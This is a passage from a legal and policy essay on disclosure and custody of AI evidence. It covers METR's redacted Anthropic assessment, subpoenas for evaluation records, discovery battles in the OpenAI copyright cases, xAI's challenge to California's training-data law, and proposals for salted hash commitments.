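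Unlike access to FrontierMath, which was governed by contracts, tests of nuclear weapons knowledge are governed by secrecy law. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting in 2024. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. A model's correct answer might therefore be classified, and most of the developer's engineers wouldn't be allowed to read it. It is uncertain how far the rule binds private parties. The government dropped its best-known attempt to enforce it, a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*, before an appeals court could rule.

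OpenAI had more access to FrontierMath than a developer should have to a test of its own models. With a classified nuclear-risk evaluation, the developer of a model that fails may see too little to fix the model, and the public has to rely on a summary. A salted commitment would still have some use here, because the agency could later open it for an inspector or judge with the right clearance. In a civil lawsuit, though, the government can assert the state secrets privilege, which could keep the records out of court even if the developer and its opponent both wanted them admitted. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators, which would give people some reason to trust a tester whose test they can't see.

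### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

An evaluator sometimes bases its conclusions on information the developer keeps secret. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff saw internal benchmark scores, training data on unreleased models and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

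Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

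Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason, which concerns safety, is plausible, but both reasons justify hiding the same passages, so outsiders can't tell how much each influenced the redactions.

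Redactions have mattered less in some of METR's other work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In a 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR found the company's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR was vouching there for redactions to another organization's report, and a second reviewer would have to do the same for the November assessment.

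A commitment would solve part of the problem for later readers. If METR published a salted hash of the full report alongside the redacted one, a court or congressional committee that obtained the full report in 2028 could confirm that nobody had altered the text since 2026. METR could also commit to each redacted passage separately, so that Anthropic could release some of them later without exposing the rest. These passages need salts even more than test answers do, because readers can see the sentence around a missing number. Without a salt, a reader could recover a redacted speed-up between 1.0 and 9.9 by trying at most 90 values.

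This would prove what METR wrote, but not that its reasoning was correct. To check the reasoning, the reader would also need the data, so METR and Anthropic should hash each dataset when they transfer it and list the hashes in the report. The hashes wouldn't show whether Anthropic had supplied selective or mistaken figures. Nobody is obliged to open a commitment, so the public will learn nothing more unless Anthropic agrees to open it or an authority requires it.

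Anthropic might object that a commitment makes leaks more damaging, because anyone who leaked the report with its salts could prove it was genuine. This drawback is real but small for a company that wants people to believe an outside assessment. The method would also suit California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, which lets large developers redact the safety documents they have to publish but requires them to describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a developer published a commitment to the unredacted document on the day it released the redacted one, the state could check that the developer had kept the original.

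### Subpoenas for safety-test records

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and said lawmakers should want to see METR's full report. They could presumably ask METR for it too. A litigant could also seek it from METR, since Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows subpoenas to people and organisations outside the lawsuit. A confidentiality agreement doesn't cancel a subpoena, although it may require the evaluator to warn the developer, which can then object in court.

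METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, and controls that let only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's output. These are sensible protections against gossip and hackers. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the document doesn't mention subpoenas, and none of the measures it describes would excuse METR from obeying one.

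American law seems to have no general privilege for AI safety tests. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The work-product rule protects material that a party or its representative prepares because it expects a lawsuit, which is rarely why a company runs routine tests before release. Larkfield could have its lawyers commission every test, but a judge might well conclude that it would have run the same tests anyway.

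The closest fit is the "self-critical analysis" privilege, which some courts have used to protect candid internal reviews. The rationale is that companies will examine themselves less honestly if plaintiffs can read the findings. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply the privilege to routine safety reviews conducted before an accident. The court thought companies already had strong reasons to do such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. The same reasoning would probably apply to tests of an AI model, though this is an inference, since the case concerned safety reviews on a ship.

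The evaluator can still ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena under Rule 45 if it would reveal trade secrets or confidential research, or to issue a protective order restricting who can read the material. Congress, however, has long maintained that privileges created by courts don't bind its investigations. Under SB 53, the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to the state are exempt from public-records requests, but a litigant can still ask the developer for its own copies.

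Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping less data. An evaluator could let protected hardware release only the scores, or delete transcripts on a fixed schedule and keep their hashes. It would have to stop deleting once it had a legal duty to preserve the records, and anyone who disputed an old score would find only a hash. Once the questions no longer need to be secret, it may be better for Larkfield to keep the transcripts and the evaluator to keep the hashes. A litigant would then have to get the transcripts from Larkfield, and could use the evaluator's hashes to check that Larkfield hadn't edited them.

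## Court-ordered inspection in the OpenAI copyright cases

Copyright lawsuits provide the most detailed record so far of what American courts will make an AI developer disclose. Authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their work to train its models. Since 2024 they have fought with the company over access to its training data and its users' ChatGPT conversations.

Judges have usually granted access while limiting who can inspect the material, where, and how much of it they can see. No court appears to have ordered a developer to hand over a copy of a frontier model's weights. The most bitter dispute is over whether OpenAI destroyed evidence, and a dated cryptographic commitment to its logs would have settled part of it.

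### Training data in a locked room

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality by factors such as the amount at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

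Training data is clearly relevant to a claim that a developer copied books to train a model, but the plaintiff doesn't automatically get all of it. In June 2025, a magistrate judge let the image company Midjourney withhold every dataset that hadn't come from LAION, the source named in the artists' claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Midjourney May Withhold Some Datasets Used to Train AI* (2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ordered Meta to produce the datasets it had used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training. But he found that the raw data behind them was so large that producing it would be too burdensome, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

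*Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors, produced an early template for inspection. In September 2024, the two sides agreed that the authors' lawyers and experts could examine training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. By February 2025, according to Debevoise, the court had also ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset under a security protocol.

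Anthropic and a group of authors proposed similar terms to a judge in February 2025. Under their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code* (2025), reviewers show government identification, sign a log and leave phones, cameras and drives outside the room. They use an offline computer with Python and a few data-analysis packages. They can take notes but can't copy data into them, and Anthropic may watch from outside the room to check that they don't. A reviewer who wants to keep an excerpt saves it in a "Print Request" folder, and Anthropic has five business days to hand it over or object.

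The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers could search the data on laptops OpenAI supplied, and the court agreed. In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the publishers say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress.

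In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI disputes this in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, saying that the publishers requested a change to the machine, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where they shouldn't have been storing their work. According to OpenAI, no data was lost and the publishers only had to run the searches again. Whoever was right, days of an expert's work depended on a computer that OpenAI controlled. An inspection protocol should therefore give the visitors a backup that the host can't alter, perhaps encrypted with the visitors' key.

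Inspection also leaves the searching to the plaintiffs. Authors suing Google asked the court to make the company identify which of their works were in its training datasets. The magistrate judge refused because the only way to find out was to examine datasets that Google had already produced, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen denies Plaintiffs’ motion* (2025). This seems fair if the developer has no better tools for searching than the plaintiffs do, but the publishers now say that OpenAI had better ones.

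### Trade secrets and protective orders

Federal law has no absolute privilege for trade secrets, as the Supreme Court noted in 1979. Rule 26 lets a judge limit how the other side sees a secret or, in some cases, block disclosure entirely. Typically the company shows that disclosure would harm it, the opponent shows that it needs the information, and the judge looks for terms that meet both concerns. A protective order can usually keep a secret from competitors and the public, so judges tend to restrict access rather than deny it.

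The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), which covers the authors' cases against OpenAI, sets three levels of confidentiality: "confidential", "attorneys' eyes only" and "source code". A company's executives normally can't see the opponent's material at the stricter levels, so the Times's lawyers and experts might read material that its managers can't.

These orders can also cover evaluation data. In Dow Jones's suit against Perplexity, an AI search company, the *Dow Jones v Perplexity Source Code Protocol* (2026) defines source code material to include test scripts, test data and files that support the evaluation of models. A developer might therefore have to provide its private test questions in an inspection room along with its code. It's unclear whether wording like this would cover weights.

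Judges sometimes bar a particular expert from seeing confidential material. Artists suing Stability AI, Midjourney and others chose as their expert Ben Zhao, a computer scientist who builds tools that help artists resist AI training. In July 2025, a magistrate judge barred him from the companies' confidential material and source code because his work made him a "functional competitor", according to Konnath (2025), in *Artists' Expert Can't View Some Material In Stability AI Row*. The companies argued in their *Defendants opposition to Dr Ben Zhao Aug 14 2025* (2025) that he was developing software to "poison" the models at issue. The concern was reasonable, but few people have the expertise to analyse these systems, and many of them work for AI companies or study how to attack their products.

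Work-product protection is harder to overcome than trade secrecy. In *Disney v. Midjourney*, the film studios had tried many prompts before choosing examples for their complaint, and Midjourney asked for the prompts they left out. The magistrate judge refused in June 2026 because the unused prompts would reveal the lawyers' thinking (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). Tushnet, a copyright scholar, thinks the ruling makes it harder to find out how much effort it takes to make a model copy something. Tests that Larkfield's lawyers design for a particular lawsuit would probably get the same protection.

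### The chat logs

The publishers also want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users. The evidence is in OpenAI's logs of conversations, which users can delete.

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI stop deleting logs. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, according to *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025). On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, finding it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve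 User Data* (2025). The court ended OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve these logs that October.

Meanwhile, the two sides negotiated over a sample of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. By July 2025, the publishers were asking for 120 million. They then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with names and other personal details removed. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.

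On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that she thought conversations without any of the publishers' content could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. If OpenAI claims that people mostly use ChatGPT for other purposes, the publishers need to see those uses. She found that the small sample, the removal of personal details and the protective order gave users enough protection.

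Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein thought its users had weaker privacy interests because they had given their conversations to the company voluntarily. He also found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. That may be the most important part of the ruling for a developer, because it means that a court can reject its offer to run the search itself. Since the other side can't check a search it didn't run, a court can do this even when the developer's search would disclose much less.

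OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions. At a January hearing, Wang said 15.4 million logs were affected, so each had more than 1,200 redactions on average. She called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on January 22, a week before the period for gathering facts closed.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

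### The sanctions motion

In July 2026, the publishers filed a new motion accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. Much of the public version of their memorandum is redacted, and its claims are allegations except where it quotes a ruling.

The publishers say OpenAI misled the court for two years about its ability to search its data. They say that by June 2023, an internal effort called Project Giraffe had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed personal details from them. They also say OpenAI's staff had tools to search for the publishers' articles in both training data and conversations. This emerged in April 2026, when OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, testified for a second time. Wang had ordered the second session after finding that Monaco was poorly prepared for the first and that OpenAI's side had obstructed the questioning with objections.

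The publishers also say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued in December 2023 and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They say these deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error.

Under Rule 37, if a party disobeys a discovery order, the judge can bar it from using certain evidence or treat disputed facts as proved. If a party loses electronic evidence that it should have kept, the judge first asks whether it took reasonable steps to keep the evidence and whether anything can replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent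 of it.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs and to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" reproduction of their articles. They also want the court to tell the jury about that finding, bar OpenAI from disputing it, and award the publishers their legal costs.

In its August 2026 response, OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, according to Moreno (2026). It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", and said it had carried out one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December. Both sides have asked Stein to decide the fair use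 question without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 outside briefs, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

The publishers' strongest argument seems to be about conversations deleted after May 13, 2025, because for those they need to show only that OpenAI disobeyed a clear order. Their complaint that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs is weaker. Compression made the logs slow and expensive to search but didn't necessarily destroy them, since OpenAI had to decompress stored conversations to make the 20-million sample.

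The replaced conversations could matter more than their number suggests. If OpenAI is right that 99.99% of the sample is irrelevant, only about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations are relevant. Replacing 5% of the sample would remove about 100 of these if users deleted chats regardless of content, but about 500 if they were five times as likely to delete a relevant one. Stein's remark about why users delete chats makes the higher figure plausible, though nobody has shown that users deleted relevant chats more often.

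The dispute also shows how the "possession, custody, or control" requirement can exclude evidence. The publishers say OpenAI told them it doesn't have possession, custody or control of its business customers' ChatGPT logs. A company that stores data for a customer can argue that the customer should produce it. Federal courts in New York often ask whether a party has the practical ability to obtain a document, as well as a legal right to it. Larkfield probably couldn't use this argument for its own weights, because it could retrieve them from a cloud company whenever it liked.

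### Models and weights

Plaintiffs have had mixed success in extending discovery to models that their complaints don't mention. In December 2024, the New York court refused authors' requests for information about additional OpenAI models and Microsoft's own models. A month later, the court in *Tremblay* allowed discovery about some recent and unreleased OpenAI models. Lawyers in a case against the data company Databricks argued over both rulings in a joint letter, *In Re Mosaic LLM Litigation* (2025). The plaintiffs quoted the *Tremblay* court as finding the requests reasonable, while Databricks replied that the court had merely adopted OpenAI's compromise, which covered only "GPT-class" models.

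The Databricks dispute was about DBRX, a language model from March 2024. Authors had sued over the older MPT models from MosaicML, a company Databricks bought in 2023. They also wanted the training data for DBRX, arguing that the same team had built that model and that Databricks couldn't escape discovery by giving its newest model a different name. Databricks said the complaints never mentioned DBRX, and that it hadn't trained the model on Books3, the collection of pirated books at the centre of the case. It had already produced more than 40 terabytes of material about the MPT models. It's unclear how the magistrate judge ruled.

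Databricks had already published DBRX's weights, so the authors could download the whole model. They still needed the training data, because nobody can get a list of the training books from the weights. This may be why the weights have played such a small part in these cases. The plaintiffs mainly want to know what the model was trained on and what it produced, and datasets and logs show that more directly.

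One order, in *Disney v. Midjourney*, does mention weights. According to Tushnet, it requires the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" how they developed or trained any image or video AI intended for consumers that features the works in the case, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". Under that standard, a party can usually choose a few documents that establish the point, so a description might be enough. The order also applies to film studios rather than a frontier developer. Midjourney has asked a district judge to overturn parts of it, according to the Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*.

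No published order seems to require a developer to give its opponent a copy of frontier weights. One may still exist, since courts seal some orders and many discovery agreements never become public. Weights are not exempt from discovery, because Rule 34 covers electronic data of any kind. An expert with the weights could measure exactly how likely a model is to reproduce each sentence of a book, which is much harder to do through a chat window. A judge who thought this mattered would probably order supervised access to the running model. Larkfield would then have to provide two GPU servers in the inspection room as well as a laptop.

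The Times's original complaint asked the court to order the destruction of models and training sets that incorporate its work. A developer facing such a claim has to preserve the model as evidence during the case and may have to delete it afterwards if the plaintiff wins. Deletion would conflict with any promise to keep the model permanently.

### Who controls the proof

Cen, Ismael and Zheng argue in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that AI companies have too much power over what their opponents can prove. In the cases they studied, the company tends to argue that the plaintiff hasn't shown a need for the evidence, and that producing it would be too costly or would reveal secrets. Together these arguments create a "Catch-22", because the plaintiff often can't show that need without the evidence itself. Cen and colleagues call the result the "privatization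 of proof", meaning that authority over evidence shifts in practice from courts to private companies.

Their clearest example is about DNA software. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California court refused to let a defendant see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how well a DNA sample matches a suspect. The court thought that published descriptions and studies were enough. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it. The defence could also point to FST, a rival program whose code discarded some data. This step was undocumented and turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

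Cen and colleagues list seven things plaintiffs lack: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They argue that a court can often substitute one kind of access for another, which would let a company protect what it considers most sensitive. They propose a three-part test for when a company's control over evidence goes too far, drawing on ideas such as proportionality and feasible alternatives. Substitution seems especially suitable for weights. If Larkfield let an expert run thousands of queries and see the probability of every token, the expert would rarely need the weights file.

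The copyright cases only partly support their argument. In *Kadrey*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that plaintiffs seeking discovery don't have to prove their case, only that what they want is a worthwhile endeavour under Rule 26. OpenAI's opponents eventually got the 20 million conversations they wanted, but the publishers say it took at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings to get the discovery they sought. The Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, according to MTSU's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI*. A freelance writer with the same complaint would probably have had to give up.

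Developers also have serious arguments for narrow access. Producing data on this scale takes engineers away from other work, though an outsider can't easily check a company's estimate of how much time this takes. Privacy is a stronger objection, because the people whose conversations OpenAI produced are not parties to the lawsuit. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, complained of having to turn over "tens of millions of highly personal conversations". Brittain's *OpenAI Fights Order to Turn Over 20 Million Chats* reports a Times spokesperson's reply that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI had anonymised the chats and a protective order covered them. That reply overstates the protection, because people often identify themselves through details that no redaction tool recognises.

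The best argument against handing over weights is the risk of theft. A court can punish a lawyer who leaks a file in violation of a protective order, but the order can't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into an expert witness's computer. Judges should therefore be much more reluctant to let a copy of the weights leave the developer's premises than a copy of a dataset, which a thief can't run as a model. So far judges haven't had to decide whether to let weights leave.

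The TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would make it easier for copyright owners to get training records. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained a model on their work could ask a court clerk for a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit or persuading a judge. The developer would have to provide copies of the works it used or records that identify them. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the works unless it could show otherwise.

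The bill would break the Catch-22 for training data at little cost to the copyright owner. It doesn't require developers to produce weights or users' conversations, so it poses little risk to custody. The main burden on developers would be handling large numbers of requests, and they would need a searchable index of their training data. They might also raise constitutional objections like those xAI has made to California's training-data law.

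### What a dated commitment would have settled

Nobody seems to have used cryptographic commitments to logs or datasets in these cases, so their effect has to be inferred. Suppose OpenAI had hashed each conversation with a separate salt soon after it ended, combined the hashes in a Merkle tree and published the root in a public log. A tree of 50 billion conversations has 36 levels, so OpenAI could have proved that a conversation belonged to the original record with 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes. Proofs for the whole 20-million-conversation sample would total about 23 gigabytes.

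The publishers could have chosen the sample at random after OpenAI had committed to the logs. For each conversation they picked, OpenAI would have had to produce the original or admit it was gone. It couldn't have substituted another without the publishers noticing, and both sides would have known exactly how many of the sampled conversations were missing. Regular proofs of retrievability could have exposed large-scale deletion much earlier. The publishers would still have received edited text, whose hash doesn't match the original's, so a neutral expert would have had to compare the two versions.

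This could work without keeping everyone's deleted chats. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI could erase the text and the salt but keep the hash, which on its own reveals nothing about what the user wrote. The record would show that a conversation had existed and been deleted. Nobody could recover the text from it, so a judge who wanted the contents would still have to order OpenAI to preserve them.

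Hashes would also have helped with a dispute in May 2026. After months of opposing production of the 78 million conversations, OpenAI said they had been available on the inspection computer since April 2025. The publishers said OpenAI either hadn't known this or had hidden the conversations there. If OpenAI had given the publishers a signed list of every dataset in the sandbox, with its hash and a short description, the publishers could have checked within minutes whether the conversations were there.

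But the central accusation is that OpenAI lied about being able to search its data, and a hash can't show what the company's software could do or what its staff knew. A commitment also couldn't have decided whether 20 million conversations were proportionate, whether users' privacy should have counted for more, or whether OpenAI deleted logs to hurt the publishers' case.

For training data, a commitment would be better evidence that a work was included than that it was left out. OpenAI could show that an exact copy of an article was in a registered dataset, but a copy with one extra space has a different hash, so failing to find a match proves little. Even if Databricks had committed to a DBRX dataset without Books3, it would still have had to show that it trained the model on that dataset.

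A commitment also has to exist before the dispute. The Times sued about a year after ChatGPT launched, and hashes OpenAI made after the lawsuit couldn't have shown what it had already deleted.

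## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, so any competitor can read it, whereas a judge in a lawsuit can limit who sees a developer's secrets. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, asked a federal court to strike the law down. It argued that AB 2013 unlawfully compels it to speak, destroys its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague.

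AB 2013 doesn't cover weights or test results, but developers could use xAI's arguments against it to challenge a duty to register a model's hash or publish an audit. xAI's speech claim will probably fail, and a similar claim against registering a hash would be even weaker. Its property claim also looks weak against a requirement to publish a summary of training data, but would be much stronger against an order to publish weights.

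### What developers must publish

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, the rough number of data points, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

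The required summary reveals far less than the inspections in the copyright cases. An illustrator might find a source and a range of dates to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The twelve topics also don't include any evidence that the summary is true. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

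xAI nevertheless called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In January 2026, it asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

### Why the district court refused an injunction

In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's bid to block the law. He accepted that xAI could sue, since California hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But xAI also had to show that it was likely to win, and he found that it hadn't shown this for any of its three claims.

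On the speech claim, Bernal treated the summary as commercial speech because it helps customers choose between models. A customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data, for example. Commercial speech gets less constitutional protection than political speech. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints, but Bernal found nothing in the law to support this. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on speech, because later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

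The property claim failed because xAI did not show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret. Bernal found that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company may hesitate to describe a secret in court, even to protect it, but federal courts often let litigants file such details under seal. xAI can still try to prove the claim with specific examples.

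xAI argued that the law is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal replied that the twelve topics make clear what a summary should contain, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He left some questions open, such as whether data used in "development" differs from data used in "training".

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. At the hearing on November 18, 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate reporting, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28.

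### Three tests for compelled statements

The outcome depends heavily on which test the judges apply. California wants the most lenient test, which asks little more than whether the law is rational. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. Bernal used a test between the two. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers worry most about a broad ruling for strict scrutiny, because it could endanger nearly any disclosure law.

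No court appears to have ruled on a duty to register a model hash, so the last three columns below are inferences.

| Test | What the government must show | Registering a hash | Submitting to an audit | Publishing a data summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the government's purpose, and not unduly burdensome | Almost certainly valid | Almost certainly valid | Probably valid |
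| *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary | Probably valid | Probably valid | Probably valid, but depends on evidence of its usefulness |
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably invalid |

A requirement to disclose a hash has a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge because a hash is a short fact that expresses no opinion. An audit requirement mostly regulates conduct, since Larkfield only has to let somebody run tests, and limits on government searches may matter more than free speech. Free speech becomes a more serious issue if Larkfield has to publish the results or comment on them. A law that made Larkfield publish its entire training set would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, because a summary or a confidential inspection would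 usually be enough.

In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain large price increases to a state agency. The court distinguished reports to an agency from statements a company must make directly to the public. It saw "compelling reasons" not to presume that strict scrutiny applies to such reports, though it treated the ones in this case as commercial speech and found that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. AB 2013 requires companies to post the training-data summary on their own websites. California could make the law easier to defend by having companies file the summary with an agency that would then publish it, which is how a model registry would already work.

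In the climate decision of November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. But it held that the state probably can't make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The court applied strict scrutiny to both of those requirements because suppliers' and customers' emissions had too little to do with a company's own transactions, and the risk reports required subjective predictions.

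A summary of training data seems closer to a disclosure of a company's own emissions, because it describes what went into the product. The hash of a model on sale should qualify too. A model that Larkfield uses only internally is harder to classify, because it has no customers whom the information could help. If the court required a link to a sale, a registry of unreleased models could face strict scrutiny, even though those may be the models a safety regulator most wants to know about.

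The Supreme Court may change the tests. The drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon decision, and in June 2026 it invited the federal government's views. The Court does this in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). In a brief in that case, xAI (2026) argued that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle".

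### Safety reports in California and New York

Transformer lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger. Both deal more directly with custody than AB 2013 does.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign spy stole Larkfield's model and no one was killed or injured, Larkfield would not have to report the theft under this rule.

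The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was stricter than SB 53. It required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, and to record their safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, though the 72-hour deadline remained. Those changes probably narrowed the difference between the two laws on stolen weights.

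Like SB 53, the RAISE Act lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The New York bill also let the attorney general request a copy of the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. New York's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets, but a company may have to justify the claim if it is challenged. This gives journalists more grounds to challenge withholding than they have under SB 53, whose blanket exemption for reports to the state gives developers more certainty.

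The climate decision suggests that some parts of these laws are easier to defend in court than others. A description of how Larkfield guards its weights is mostly factual. An assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe requires predictions, so Larkfield could compare it to the climate-risk reports the Ninth Circuit rejected. California could answer that the assessment is about the product itself, and that SB 53 mainly makes developers publish work they have already done. That answer seems stronger for a model on sale than for one used internally.

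### When disclosing a secret takes property

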